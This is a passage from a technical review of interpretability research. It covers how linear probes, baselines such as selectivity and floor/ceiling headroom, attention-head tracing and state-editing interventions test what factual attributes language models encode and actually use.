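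They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 when the correct answer is ranked first, 1/2 when it is ranked second, and so on. For facts about people, the average was 0.69 at the best layer and already 0.44 at the token embeddings, before the model had done any processing. On T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to Wikidata facts, the top answer was right 53–55% of the time in three models, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer.

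These results fit the idea that an entity's hidden state holds several attributes at once, each readable by its own linear map. But each run used one of five sentence templates, and some of these put the relation before the name, as in "The century in which {} was born is the". In those runs, the hidden state at the name could already reflect the question. The team also did not test whether the MLPs of these larger models select attributes as the theory describes.

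## How much of a probe's score needs no recall

A probe can score well on a fact that the model has not retrieved. There are at least four ways this can happen:

- The probe learns common answers from its training examples. If most landmarks in the training data are in France, a probe that always answers "France" will often be right.
- The entity's name gives the value away, as "BMW M Coupe" gives away the manufacturer.
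- The attribute in the prompt predicts the target attribute, as birth year predicts death year.
- The probe recognises an entity from its training data and repeats that entity's label, which is the risk with folds that share entities.

Researchers have developed controls for each of these, but no single control covers them all.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang used their control task, in which every word has a fixed random label, to measure how much a probe memorises. They define selectivity as

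selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For their part-of-speech probes on ELMo's first layer, selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the small neural network.

Selectivity can change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there, not because that layer represents parts of speech better.

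Pimentel and colleagues criticise this design in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). A lookup table with no learned weights solves a control task by returning a word's label if the word occurred in the training data and the most common label otherwise. The best possible control score therefore depends mainly on how many test words also occur in the training data.

The control score also depends on the representation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights. In Hewitt and Liang's results, it ranged from 65.2% on ELMo's second layer to 75.7% on an untrained network. A control task therefore doesn't isolate what the probe contributes.

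If all the prompts about an entity are in the same fold, the control score is at chance by design, so a score at chance doesn't rule out the other shortcuts.

A probe for facts can have high selectivity even if the model has retrieved nothing about the subject. For example, a probe that detects "BMW" in a car's name would name the manufacturer of BMWs outside its training set and fail on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property, which is too strong for facts.

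### Learning a fact and learning to recall it

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) measured how much such cues contribute. It studied optimised prompts instead of probes, but the same problem arises because researchers fit both to example facts.

The facts came from LAMA, a benchmark that asks a model to fill in the missing word in sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". Zhong's team tested the language model BERT on 41 relations from Wikidata. Earlier researchers had raised BERT's score by optimising the prompts on a separate set of facts, and took the higher score as evidence that BERT contained more facts than previously thought. They assumed that knowing one fact, such as Dante's birthplace, doesn't help predict another, such as John Donne's birthplace.

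Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption with two simple classifiers that don't use a language model. One always gave the most common answer in the training data and was right 17.3% of the time. The other, a naive Bayes classifier, also learned which words in a name go with which answers and was right 24.6% of the time. For the "manufacturer" relation, learning from names raised accuracy from 8.9% to 62.0%.

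They then optimised prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights. This copy had never been trained on text, but their own method, OptiPrompt, still produced some correct answers. Those answers must have come from patterns in the example facts used to optimise the prompts.

Finally, they divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact was easy if the naive Bayes classifier, a partly randomised copy of BERT or a fully randomised copy could predict it after training on the examples. The table gives ordinary BERT's accuracy as a percentage. AutoPrompt is an earlier method that searches for useful prompt words.

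| Prompt | All facts | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt improved on the handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its improvement is poor evidence of additional recall. OptiPrompt's 8.7-point gain on the hard facts is better evidence, although Zhong and colleagues caution that subtler patterns might also predict some of those facts.

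BERT may have stored the easy facts, such as that BMW makes the M Coupe, but a correct answer doesn't show this when the name alone is enough to guess it. Probing studies could make the same division by training a classifier on names and reporting the probe's accuracy on the entities that the classifier gets wrong.

### Conditional probing

Another common control is to train a probe on a simpler input and subtract its score from that of the hidden-state probe. This can mislead when the two inputs contain different information. Suppose the target is t = s + u, where s is the simpler input, and s and u are independent with variances of 0.8 and 0.2. If the hidden state contains only u, a probe on it has an R² of 0.2, while a probe on s has an R² of 0.8. The difference is −0.6, even though the hidden state contains all the information about t that s lacks.

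Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the probe both inputs:

conditional score = score(baseline and hidden state) − score(baseline alone)

In the example, the difference is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. For linear probes, dividing the difference by 1 minus the baseline's R² gives the squared partial correlation, which here is 0.2/0.2 = 1.

Using conditional probing instead of simple subtraction affects conclusions about depth. With subtraction, the part-of-speech information in ELMo fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues found that it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. About half of the apparent decline was in information that the word vectors already supplied.

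Something similar could explain part of why Lei and Cooper's scores for unrequested attributes drop in late layers. Those layers might discard information about which element the prompt names but keep other information that helps predict the element's group. A researcher could check this by giving the probe both the late state and the model's starting vector for the element's symbol.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

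Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score has no fixed meaning without two reference points. The floor is the highest R² possible from a limited set of inputs, which the researcher chooses to suit the question. The ceiling is the highest R² possible from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe's share of it is

share = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

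Two probes with the same R² can have very different shares:

| R² | Floor | Ceiling | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 |

In the first case, the simple inputs were enough to get most of the score. In the second, most of the full input's gain over the simple inputs comes from the hidden state.

The headroom can shrink because the floor rises or because the ceiling falls. Garg showed the ceiling falling in small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies, a task for which the floor and ceiling can both be calculated exactly. When sampling noise in the studies increased, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's share of the headroom hardly changed, going from 0.78 to 0.82. The data had become less informative, but the transformer was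 still extracting about the same proportion of the available information.

For a single set of prompts and labels, the floor and ceiling are the same at every layer, so converting scores to shares rescales the curve of scores by depth without changing its shape. The conversion matters more when comparing attributes or datasets, because their floors can differ.

### Geography

Garg applied this method to probes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), which predicted the locations of places and the dates of people, works and news headlines from Llama 2's hidden states. The floor uses only the name's spelling, represented by counts of every run of two to four characters. These counts can pick up cues such as the state in "Iowa's Dallas County".

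| Dataset | Spelling floor | R², 7B | R², 70B | Share, 7B | Share, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

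The shares are approximate. Predicting a city's location from its name takes outside knowledge, so Garg could not estimate the ceilings and set them to 1. If the true ceiling is lower, positive shares are too low, but a better spelling-based predictor would raise the floor and reduce the shares.

The claim that Llama 2 encodes locations held for the world and the United States but not for New York City, where the smaller model scored below the floor and the larger one scored within the floor's confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, but better use of borough names and numbers in the text would also explain the scores.

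A stronger baseline makes the results less impressive. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced the hidden states with static word vectors, which summarise the words that tend to occur near a given word. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50–0.59 for latitude and longitude, no better than predicting from spelling. But vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish between places with the same name, reached 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death.

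On the same places and people, Llama 2 7B scored 0.89 for latitude, 0.90 for longitude and 0.82 for year of death. With a ceiling of 1, its share of the headroom for latitude is (0.89 − 0.79)/(1 − 0.79) ≈ 0.48. For year of death the share is only 0.10, compared with 0.46 when measured from the spelling floor.

The spelling floor shows how much a probe can predict without any knowledge of the place. The stronger floor uses an entry's vector, which already summarises text about the place. A model that retrieved the same associations from a name would have recalled something, so this floor is a poor test of whether the model recalled anything. It is more useful for testing whether the model has a detailed map.

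Barenholtz found little evidence of a detailed map. Giving every place the average coordinates of its country yields an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the probe's predictions for Llama correlated only weakly with the true values, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its country raised the R² for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93. The probe seems to read mostly which country a place is in. The model may well have recalled the country, but that is a much coarser fact than the place's location.

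### Truth

Garg also re-analysed probes that Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained to separate true statements from false ones. Here the floor is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the words and character sequences in the statement. This accuracy was near chance on most datasets but reached 0.97–0.99 on two that compare the sizes of numbers. A high probe score within those two datasets is therefore little evidence that the model represents truth.

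Marks and Tegmark's main evidence was that a probe trained on one kind of statement also worked on another. Garg calculated a transfer floor for this result by training the text classifier on the probe's source data and applying it unchanged to the target data. The table gives accuracies, and chance is 0.50.

| Training statements | Test statements | Transfer floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
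| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| City locations and their negations | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| City locations | Negated city locations | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows support the original claim. Wording learned from number comparisons is useless for judging translations, yet the probes transferred almost perfectly.

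The cues reverse in the last two rows. Adding "not" to a true statement about a city makes it false, so a classifier that has memorised the original city and country gets the negated version wrong. The share formula doesn't apply when the floor is far below chance, and Garg compares the accuracies directly. Only the 13B probe on negated city locations is clearly above chance. Both successful transfers used training data that included statements of opposite kinds.

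Garg's other examples show that how far a probe beats its floor depends on what it predicts. For Othello, a floor that tracks who placed each disc but ignores later flips was 80% accurate, better than the linear probe for black and white pieces (74%). The linear probe for the current player's and opponent's pieces recovered 92% of the headroom above a similar floor. Probes for a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status did no better than a text classifier, because the conversations had been written to reveal those attributes.

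### From atomic number to group

The choice of floor is especially important when one attribute determines another, as atomic number determines group.

The simplest baseline is a straight line fitted from atomic number to group. For the first 50 elements, with helium in group 18, this line explains only about 0.2% of the variance in group number, while a lookup table from atomic number to group explains all of it.

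One reasonable floor between these extremes predicts a held-out element's group as the average of its two neighbours' groups (or from the only neighbour, for hydrogen and tin). For chlorine this correctly gives (16 + 18)/2 = 17. For sodium it gives (18 + 2)/2 = 10, far from the true value of 1. The rule gets 36 of the 50 elements (72%) exactly right, but its R² across all 50 is 0.237. Its accuracy is above the 0.6 that Lei and Cooper's classifiers reached in the middle layers for prompts about the group itself. However, holding out one element at a time is easier than holding out ten.

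Another floor allows the probe to combine atomic number with period:

group ≈ 27.2 + 0.72 × atomic number − 9.7 × period

A linear combination of atomic number and period explains 42% of the variance in group. A linear probe would therefore predict the group moderately well from a hidden state that contained only those two values, each in linear form.

Suppose a probe trained on prompts about atomic number predicts the group with an R² of 0.6. With a ceiling of 1, its share of the headroom depends on the floor:

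| Floor | R² of the floor | Probe's share of headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from atomic number | 0.002 | 0.60 |
| Average of neighbouring elements | 0.237 | 0.48 |
| Atomic number and period, combined linearly | 0.423 | 0.31 |
| Lookup table | 1 | No headroom |

The line and the combined formula were fitted to all 50 elements, so their scores on held-out elements would be somewhat lower.

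If the lookup table is the floor, no probe score can show that the model retrieved the group separately. This floor is appropriate if the same elements appear in the training and test data, but too strict if whole elements are held out, because a lookup table has no entry for a new element.

The straight line sets the floor too low because it assumes that the model represents atomic number as a single quantity, whereas Lei and Cooper's experiments point to something more like a spiral. A better floor would use the model's own representation of numbers. A researcher would prompt the model with the plain numbers 1 to 50, label the hidden state for 12 with magnesium's group, the state for 13 with aluminium's, and so on, and then train the usual probe. If this probe scored as well as the one trained on prompts about elements, the element probe's score would not require any chemical knowledge.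 Lei and Cooper already used a prompt about plain numbers as a control in another experiment.

### Features with no evident use

A probe that scores above a linear baseline may still detect information the model has no need to retrieve. Experiments on Llama 2 13B suggest that models linearly encode some combinations of features that have no evident use.

The experiments tested XOR, which is true when exactly one of two features is true. The inputs were statements such as "Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." They began with either "Alice:" or "Bob:", and some contained "not". The XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" is true for Alice's statements without "not" and Bob's statements with it. This combination has no obvious use in predicting the next word.

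A linear probe can't calculate XOR from the two features alone. Their four combinations form the corners of a square, with the true cases at opposite corners, so a straight line can classify at most three of them correctly. Yet linear probes on Llama's hidden states classified the XOR with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, probes could still read each feature separately, but their accuracy on the XOR was no higher than 75%. The XOR encoding therefore depends on what the model learned in training.

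The result may not apply to every model, since a preliminary attempt to reproduce it in another model reached only 75%. In Llama, the XOR was also less prominent than the two features it combines. "Contains not" and "begins with Alice" appeared in the first and third principal components, while the XOR was visible only from about the sixth onward, where each component captures less variation.

Researchers have proposed several explanations. The model may calculate one feature slightly differently when the other is present, which leaves a trace a probe can find. It may also calculate many combinations early because some will turn out to be useful. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

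Under either explanation, a probe can decode an attribute that the model may not have computed for any purpose. A model that processes "atomic number" and "Mg" might produce a state from which a probe can read the group, even if no step serves to retrieve the group. Similarly, a probe can beat a linear floor for XOR simply because the network has combined its inputs nonlinearly.

These combinations can also make a fixed probe fail. Suppose a hidden state encodes a and the XOR of a and b equally strongly, with true coded as 1 and false as −1. If b is always false in the training data, the XOR always equals a, and a probe for a learns to add the two. When b becomes true, the XOR equals −a, so the sum is 0 and the probe does no better than chance. In the city statements, probes for truth transferred well from Alice to Bob but less well from statements without "not" to statements with it. For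 attributes, b could be "the prompt asks for the group", which never changes if the probe's training data contains only prompts about groups.

### Controls for studies across attributes

A study that predicts an attribute from prompts about another should report several controls alongside the probe's score:

| Control | What it tests for |
|---|---|
| All prompts about an entity in one fold, and a rerun with one random label per entity | Labels memorised for particular entities |
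| The most common answer, and a classifier that sees only the entity's name | Common answers and cues in names |
| Several floors from the source attribute's true value, from a straight line to a flexible function | A target that follows from the source attribute |
| The same probe on a model with shuffled weights | Information that needs no training on text |
| A probe that receives both the floor's inputs and the hidden state | Whether the hidden state adds anything to those inputs |
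| For a fixed probe, a transfer floor with the same training and test prompts | Cues that carry over from one kind of prompt to another |

Garg recommends choosing the inputs for the floor before looking at the probe's scores and, when there is no obvious choice, reporting several floors with increasingly rich inputs. For the periodic table, these inputs could be the element's symbol, then its atomic number, then its atomic number and period together.

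The theoretical ceiling on a probe's score is usually 1, because the entity determines the value of most attributes, but perhaps no linear probe can reach it. A study can also report a practical ceiling, which is the score of an ordinary probe on prompts that ask for the target attribute. If that ceiling is 0.7 and the floor is 0.5, a score of 0.6 on prompts about another attribute is halfway between them.

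## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can outperform every baseline and still read information that the rest of the network doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers either trace how a fact travels through the network or change a hidden state partway through a run and see whether the answer changes.

### From the entity to the answer

Geva and colleagues propose a three-step account of recall in which attention retrieves the answer from facts that have built up at the entity's last token. They tested it on GPT-2 and GPT-J with about 1,200 prompts per model, using only prompts that the model completes correctly.

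One experiment blocked attention from the last position of the prompt to chosen earlier positions, over a window of neighbouring layers. Blocking the entity's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens cut it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation first and about the entity second.

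As evidence for this build-up, Geva and colleagues apply the model's output layer to the state as if it were the final one and take the top 50 tokens. The share of these tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity, which they call the attributes rate, reaches nearly 50%. For the American football player Joe Montana, GPT-J's tokens include "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".

The measure counts related words, whether or not they are correct values. GPT-2's tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok". The output layer also translates early states poorly, so the rate could rise with depth partly because the translation improves. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend, since the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the translation is more reliable.

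They then zeroed some of the updates at the entity's last token for ten layers in a row. Removing the early MLP updates lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88% on average, while removing the attention updates lowered it by less than 30%. The name's tokens contribute little before processing, since the average of their embeddings has an attributes rate of only about 4%.

For the last step, Geva and colleagues converted each attention update at the end of the prompt into tokens. In 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention update had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the entity's own state, which means attention does more than copy the leading token. When they gave the attention layers an early version of the entity's state, the answer appeared in up to 50% fewer cases,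 so retrieval at the end of the prompt depends on the earlier build-up of attributes.

### Heads that retrieve attributes nobody asked for

Attention is less selective than this account might suggest. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) examined individual attention heads, mainly in the open model Pythia 2.8B. They split each head's direct contribution to the scores of possible next tokens according to which earlier tokens it came from.

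Some attention heads, called subject heads, draw over ten times as much of their effect on the answer from the entity's name as from the words for the relation. They retrieve the same attributes whatever the question is, so one of them still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads have the opposite ratio and promote many values of the right type, such as a range of countries, whichever entity the prompt names. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the end of the prompt also promote values of the right type.

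The correct answer scores highest because both subject heads and relation heads add to its score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt is "The Colosseum is in the country of", subject heads add 2 points each to Italy and Rome, and relation heads add 1.5 points each to Italy and Spain. Italy gets 3.5 points, Rome 2 and Spain 1.5. This sum has the same form as a relation decoder, βWs + b, where the subject heads supply the entity term, βWs, and the relation heads supply the anchor, b.

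The model's actual rankings show traces of this. For the country of the Colosseum, Italy came first and Rome third. For the sport of the quarterback Tom Brady, "football" came first and "quarterback" fifth. Attributes less closely related to the answer ranked much lower, such as "Queen Elizabeth", which came 220th when the prompt asked for England's capital. The behaviour of individual heads is more direct evidence than these high ranks, because Rome may rank high through its association with Italy and not because a head retrieved it separately. However, the dataset has only 106 prompts, and Chughtai and colleagues did not measure how much each mechanism matters overall.

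Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied one attribute, the sport an athlete plays, in more detail in the same model. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. One attention head in layer 16 had a large effect on the answer and usually read from the last token of the athlete's name. The team multiplied that head's weights by the output layer's weights for the three sports, which gave them a linear probe without any training. When this probe replaced all the later processing at the name, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

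The same probe was already about 90% accurate at layer 6, and it lost little accuracy when the input was only the athlete's name. The model evidently retrieves the sport when it processes the name, whether or not a question follows. Because the probe's weights come from the model, the probe can't have memorised labels, and it reads the sport by a route that the model itself uses. The choice of athletes is a possible weakness, because if the model guesses a sport it hasn't learned, it is right a third of the time, and the 50% threshold only partly excludes these lucky guesses.

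Information about the relation comes mostly from parts of the prompt other than the last token of the first entity's name. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) asked models to fill in two names missing from a text. Just before the model wrote the second name, they recorded each attention head's contribution and trained a linear classifier to identify the relation between the two entities. With five relations and five examples of each, accuracy was 90–91% in all four models. When the classifier received only what each head had drawn from the last token of the first entity's name, accuracy was about 65%. This is still far above the 20% expected by chance, probably because the entity's type narrows down the possible relations.

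Results varied widely across 16 relations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score was 99% for a star's constellation but 40% for "part of". Precision was higher for relations where the classifier relied on fewer heads. Popovič and Färber caution that their analysis explains the classifier's decisions and not the model's computation, so the model may not need the heads that matter to the classifier.

### What this predicts for probes

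These findings predict much of what Lei and Cooper saw when they retrained probes on prompts about another attribute. By the middle layers, an element's hidden state should hold many attributes, and subject heads should have copied some of them to the end of the prompt, regardless of which attribute the prompt asks about. A probe for an element's group should therefore work on prompts about its atomic number.

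In later layers, the model keeps adding evidence for the requested value but need not add more about other attributes. All updates add to the same vector, so an attribute that gets no further support becomes a smaller part of it. This makes the attribute harder to read with a probe that penalises large weights. The gap between matching and non-matching prompts should therefore widen with depth, as it did.

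On this account, the model retrieves magnesium's group because it has read "Mg", not because the question is about atomic number. Information about the group reaches the end of the prompt as a by-product. This is a weaker claim than "indirect recall", which suggests that recalling one attribute leads to recalling another.

The account doesn't explain why non-matching prompts beat no-mention prompts near half depth. If the attributes come from the element's token, probes should do at least as well there. Ambiguous symbols such as "In" remain a better explanation. The tracing studies also used different models than Lei and Cooper did and mostly looked at answers that are words, so nobody has shown that Llama retrieves atomic numbers this way. A researcher could test this by blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the element's symbol, a few layers at a time, and retraining the group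 probe after each block. The probe's score should fall most when the blocked layers are those that normally carry group information to the end of the prompt.

### The spiral test

Lei and Cooper did intervene on Llama 3.1 70B, though to answer a different question. They proposed that the model arranges the elements in a spiral, with coordinates

f = (r cos θ, r sin θ, r), where θ = 2πg/18

Here r is the atomic number and g is the group. Magnesium has r = 12 and g = 2, so θ is 40° and its coordinates are about (9.2, 7.7, 12). The test has four steps:

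1. Set one element aside, such as magnesium, and reduce the layer-20 hidden states of the other 49 to 30 numbers each.
2. Fit a linear map, with weights W and constant b, from these reduced states to the spiral coordinates.
3. Calculate a state for magnesium from its coordinates f₀ and the average reduced state h̄ of the other elements, using the formula below.
4. Convert the result back to a full hidden state and insert it at the last token of "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element". Then see which number the model gives.

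ĥ = h̄ + W⁺(f₀ − (Wh̄ + b))

W⁺, the pseudo-inverse of W, converts a change in coordinates into a change in the state. The prompt contains no element name and the calculation never uses magnesium's state, so a correct answer has to come from the coordinates and the arrangement of the other elements.

Lei and Cooper repeated the test with other coordinates. In the table, p is the element's period.

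| Coordinates | Answers within 2 of the true number | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral (r cos θ, r sin θ, r) | 72% | 0.82 |
| Spiral of constant radius (cos θ, sin θ, r) | 70% | 0.76 |
| Grid (r, g, p) | 48% | 0.81 |
| Line (r) | 38% | 0.89 |
| Spiral of constant radius, shuffled angles | 20% | 0.64 |
| Line, shuffled atomic numbers | 10% | 0.01 |
| Spiral, with a prompt about plain numbers | 48% | −0.49 |

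A random guess between 1 and 50 would be within 2 of the true number about 10% of the time, the same as the line with shuffled numbers.

The model's answers are more often close to the exact number with the spiral, but the line has the higher R², and with it the answers follow the order of the elements well. Lei and Cooper prefer to count close answers because the model's vectors for numbers are ordered only over short distances. For example, the vector for 10 is closer to the vector for 40 than to the vector for 21.

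The controls reasonably support a circular arrangement of the groups. Like the spiral, the grid has three coordinates and includes the group, but it does much worse, so having more coordinates doesn't explain the result. Adding shuffled angles gives worse results than adding no angles.

The control with plain numbers is harder to interpret. With the prompt "In numbers, the Arabic numeral for number", the spiral gave 24 close answers out of 50, compared with 36 for elements. Lei and Cooper conclude that the spiral reflects knowledge of the elements. But 24 is more than the 19 that the line gave for elements, and they report no result for the line on plain numbers, so it is unclear how much the angle helped when the prompt was not about elements.

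The test examines the model's geometry within a single question, not its recall of an attribute the prompt doesn't ask for. The prompt asks for the atomic number, and the researchers score the answer as an atomic number and supply both the number and the group through f₀. To test recall of the group, they could insert the same state into a prompt that asks for the group. They could also change θ while keeping r fixed to see whether the group affects the model's answer about atomic number.

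Layer 20 is only a quarter of the way through the model, well before the middle layers where non-matching prompts did better than no-mention prompts. After layer 30, the intervention stopped working because the model no longer answered with numbers. Lei and Cooper suggest that by then, hidden states at other positions, which the intervention doesn't change, have already determined the output. A failed intervention in a late layer is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing.

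### Pushing a state along a birth-year direction

Heinzerling and Inui point out in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* that a model may encode a number without using it. They used partial least squares to find directions that predict the model's answers about attributes such as birth year. To test whether these directions affect the answers, they took 100 entities not used to find the directions and added multiples of a direction to the hidden state at each entity's last token, in 80 steps from strongly negative to strongly positive.

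In Llama 2 13B, the size of the push had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the birth year the model then stated. The correlation was 0.90 for start of work but only 0.55 for longitude.

The pushes also changed the answers to other questions. Pushing along the birth year direction changed the answers about death year, and vice versa, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.68. That might be reasonable, since someone born later will usually die later. The same effect is harder to justify between birth year and area, because one is an attribute of people and the other of places, but the correlations there were 0.57 and 0.73.

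In Llama 2 7B, the effect on the targeted attribute averaged 0.65 over nine attributes, and the side effect on the others averaged 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui report averages of 0.85 and 0.58 for the 13B model, but the nine values they plot for its targeted attributes average 0.74. With that figure, the gap between effect and side effect is 0.16 in the 13B model and 0.12 in the 7B model, so the two models hardly differ. This weakens their suggestion that the smaller model relies on a common numerical scale while the larger one also has directions specific to each attribute.

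Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of a change. A push that moved the birth year by a century and the death year by one year could give a correlation of 1 for both. Some of the pushes were also unrealistically strong. The plotted changes in latitude reach hundreds of degrees, more than the full range of real latitudes, and pushes this large might disturb almost any numerical answer. The side effects would be easier to interpret if they were compared with those of random directions of the same length. The experiment shows that the birth-year direction can influence the stated year, but not that the direction is specific to birth years.

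### Changing one attribute and sparing the rest

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark for more selective edits. Instead of pushing a state in some direction, the researcher copies part of another entity's state into it:

h_new = h + Rᵀ(Rh′ − Rh)

Suppose h is the hidden state for Paris, h′ is the one for Tokyo, and the rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1 that a method has assigned to "continent". The formula replaces Paris's values along those directions with Tokyo's and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

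The Cause score is the percentage of edits that give the targeted attribute the other entity's value. The Iso score is the percentage that leave an untargeted attribute unchanged. The Disentangle score is the average of the two.

Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on five types of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs. They edited the state at the entity's last token and used facts that the model gets right. The table gives Disentangle scores for some of the methods.

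| Method | Part of the state it exchanges | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | Everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Linear adversarial probe | Directions whose removal makes the attribute hardest for a linear classifier to read | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Directions whose exchange best changes the targeted answer | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, with a penalty for changing other answers | 60.1 | 65.6 |

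An edit that did nothing would score about 50, because Cause would be close to 0 and Iso close to 100. The linear probe's directions did no better than this, and even the best method scored only 10 to 16 points higher. Directions that are good for reading an attribute can therefore be poor for changing it, as Yao and colleagues' distinction between readout weights and directions for pushing a state would suggest.

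Some attributes were much easier to separate than others. Multi-task DAS could change a city's language without changing its continent, but all the supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. Separation also improved with depth. For a city's country, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, halfway through the model, where the Disentangle score peaked.

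Country and language are hard to separate, for at least two possible reasons. The model may encode them in overlapping directions, or it may work out a city's language from its country. In the second case, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language, but the Iso score counts that as a failure. The model would then be using an attribute that the prompt didn't ask for. The Disentangle score can't distinguish between these explanations.

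Later studies found better separation on narrower tasks. *SAEBench* (2025) reports a score of 0.87 for supervised edits trained on several attributes together. It used three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates, but left out latitude and longitude, so the score isn't comparable with Huang and colleagues' 60–66%. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also found that the three city attributes can generally be separated, though results were weaker for Llama 3. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), the best place to isolate a city's language in Llama 3.1 8B was layer 14 of 32, again near the middle of the network.

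*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second neural network to choose the token and the directions to edit. This method gave the best results on the RAVEL benchmark at the time, using Llama 3 8B, but Sun and colleagues warn that such a powerful method may insert new information into the model instead of revealing what was there. The second network receives a description of the attribute to change and has access to the model's internal states as it processes the question. It could get a perfect score by replacing the whole state when the question asks about that attribute and doing nothing when it doesn't. Sun and colleagues mask part of the prompt to prevent this shortcut.

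### Unused information and artificial routes

A model can hold information that has no effect on its answer. Later layers may not read the directions that encode it, or it may be at a position that no attention head attends to. The information may also affect the token scores but be outweighed by other contributions, as when a subject head promotes "basketball" although the question is about Michael Jordan's country. A hidden state also has to support predictions beyond the next token. If the model looks up an athlete's sport as soon as it reads the name, it will not use the sport in most sentences about that athlete.

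A model may use information even if removing it in an intervention doesn't change the model's answer. Chughtai and colleagues describe several mechanisms that support the same answer, so if a researcher removes the sport from one head's output, the other mechanisms may still be enough to produce the answer.

A successful intervention can mislead too, because it may change the answer by a route that the model doesn't normally take. Suppose part of a hidden state consists of two numbers, (u, d). The first number, u, is 1 for one value of an attribute and −1 for the other, but no later layer reads it. The second, d, is always 0 in normal runs. The answer depends on the sign of

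c + 3d

where c also encodes the attribute, as 1 or −1, but reaches the output by another path.

The researcher takes an entity with state (1, 0) and c = 1, and replaces its component along (1, 1)/√2 with that of an entity whose state is (−1, 0). The difference between the states is (−2, 0), and its component along this direction is (−1, −1). The edited state is therefore (0, −1), and the output changes from 1 to 1 − 3 = −2. The answer flips as intended even though the model never reads u and d never varies outside the experiment, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model reads the attribute from this direction.

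Replacing the entire state exposes the problem, because the state becomes (−1, 0), d stays at 0, and the answer doesn't change. Researchers can run this check whenever an edit to a few directions succeeds. They can also check whether the numbers that carry the effect vary in ordinary runs.

Editing weights raises a similar difficulty, because a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact. Hase and colleagues (2023), cited by Geva and colleagues, found that researchers can change a fact by editing weights other than those that localisation methods identify as storing it.

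The Google DeepMind study is stronger than most because it combines several kinds of evidence. The team identified an attention head that affects the answer, found where it reads from, and built the probe from its weights. They also report that swapping the directions found by an ordinary trained probe changes the model's output.

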